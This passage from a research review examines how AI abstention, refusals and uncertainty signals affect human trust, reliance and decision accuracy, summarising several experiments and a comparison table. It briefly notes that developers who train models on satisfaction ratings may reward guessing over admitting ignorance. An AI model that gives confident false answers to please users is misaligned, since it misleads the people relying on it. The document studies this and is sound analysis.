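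In one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third through the sixth. In the other, it always gave advice. Whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of the decision's two good options, so the advice was equally good in both groups. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

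The analysis covered 455 of the 600 people recruited, after exclusions for failed checks. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. The two groups' responses to abstention differed by a statistically significant amount, but the size of the 15-point rise is uncertain because the first group was small.

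The AI's abstentions seem mainly to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted its advice. When these experts had first chosen a poor option, 60.6% accepted advice before the AI first abstained and 67.2% did afterwards. Among self-rated experts who always received advice, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the same period.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort self-rated experts need to reconcile each recommendation with their own judgement. On a five-point scale, these participants reported a burden of 2.1 with abstention and 2.6 without it, while the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference.

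The self-rated experts accepted more advice but did not become significantly more confident in it, so they relied on the system more without clearly trusting it more. Their final choices were also right more often than the other participants', although the researchers treat this result as exploratory. Participants' belief in their own skill predicted who responded well to abstention, but their actual skill at the task did not.

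These results provide little evidence on whether a system should know its limits, because the AI abstained at random. Its advice would have been good each time, although participants had been told that it would advise when its input was likely to help. The experiment therefore measures the effect of getting less advice and being given a reason for the gaps. A system that abstained only when its advice was poor might produce a larger benefit, or people might not notice the difference and react in the same way.

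### Why people may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal

In a study by Nahar and colleagues, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of 18 questions, depending on the participant's group. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Developers who train models on these satisfaction ratings may reward guessing, as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" already do.

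Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When a series contained two refusals, explaining that the AI had found too little or conflicting information raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

Refusing to answer some questions did not change participants' overall evaluation of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness. Participants also did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so the refusals had not made them more reliable and participants were right not to trust them more.

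By contrast, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A developer who tried to please these users by removing refusals would therefore expose them to errors that they are less likely than others to notice.

### Effects on trust, reliance and decisions

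Several of these experiments measured more than one outcome, and the outcomes did not always change together.

| Experiment | Signal | Trust | Reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Confidence that changed during the flight | Better calibrated | More reversals of responses that were not working | Fewer stalls |
| Warmsley and colleagues | Requests for help based on likely errors | About 34% and 52% higher in the two rounds | Less over-reliance and under-reliance | 95% instead of 90% in the first round |
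| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, compared with a description alone | Lower ratings of correctness | Fewer right and wrong moves accepted | Slightly worse |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Abstention at random | No significant change | Higher among self-rated experts, perhaps lower among others | Better among self-rated experts, in an exploratory analysis |

Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a signal works. A warning about a doubtful answer should lower trust in that answer, and a system that constantly overestimates its accuracy may need a signal that lowers trust in general. The review by Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results from attempts to improve appropriate reliance, which included explanations as well as confidence displays. Seven had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no clear effect.

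### Which form of the claim survives

In practice, operators' trust does not always depend on whether a system knows its limits. The trivia players adjusted their reliance on the system according to its recent accuracy, and participants in the refusal study gave similar overall ratings to systems that sometimes refused and one that never did. People can also trust a system far more than it deserves, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did.

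The claim is more plausible as a statement about warranted trust, but even then it holds only under certain conditions. A system doesn't need to assess itself if it is accurate enough for the job, or if the operator can easily check every answer or recognise the doubtful cases unaided. When none of these applies and errors would be serious, the operator cannot know which answers to rely on without a signal that tracks the system's errors. The operator also needs something useful to do when the signal appears, such as weighing the dog or calling a vet who knows about foxes.

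Under this version of the claim, the signal could come from something other than the system itself. Researchers could test whether the source matters by giving two groups of operators identical warnings, telling one group that they come from the system and the other that they come from a separate monitor. If both groups caught the same errors and accepted the same correct answers, developers could use whichever source was more accurate.
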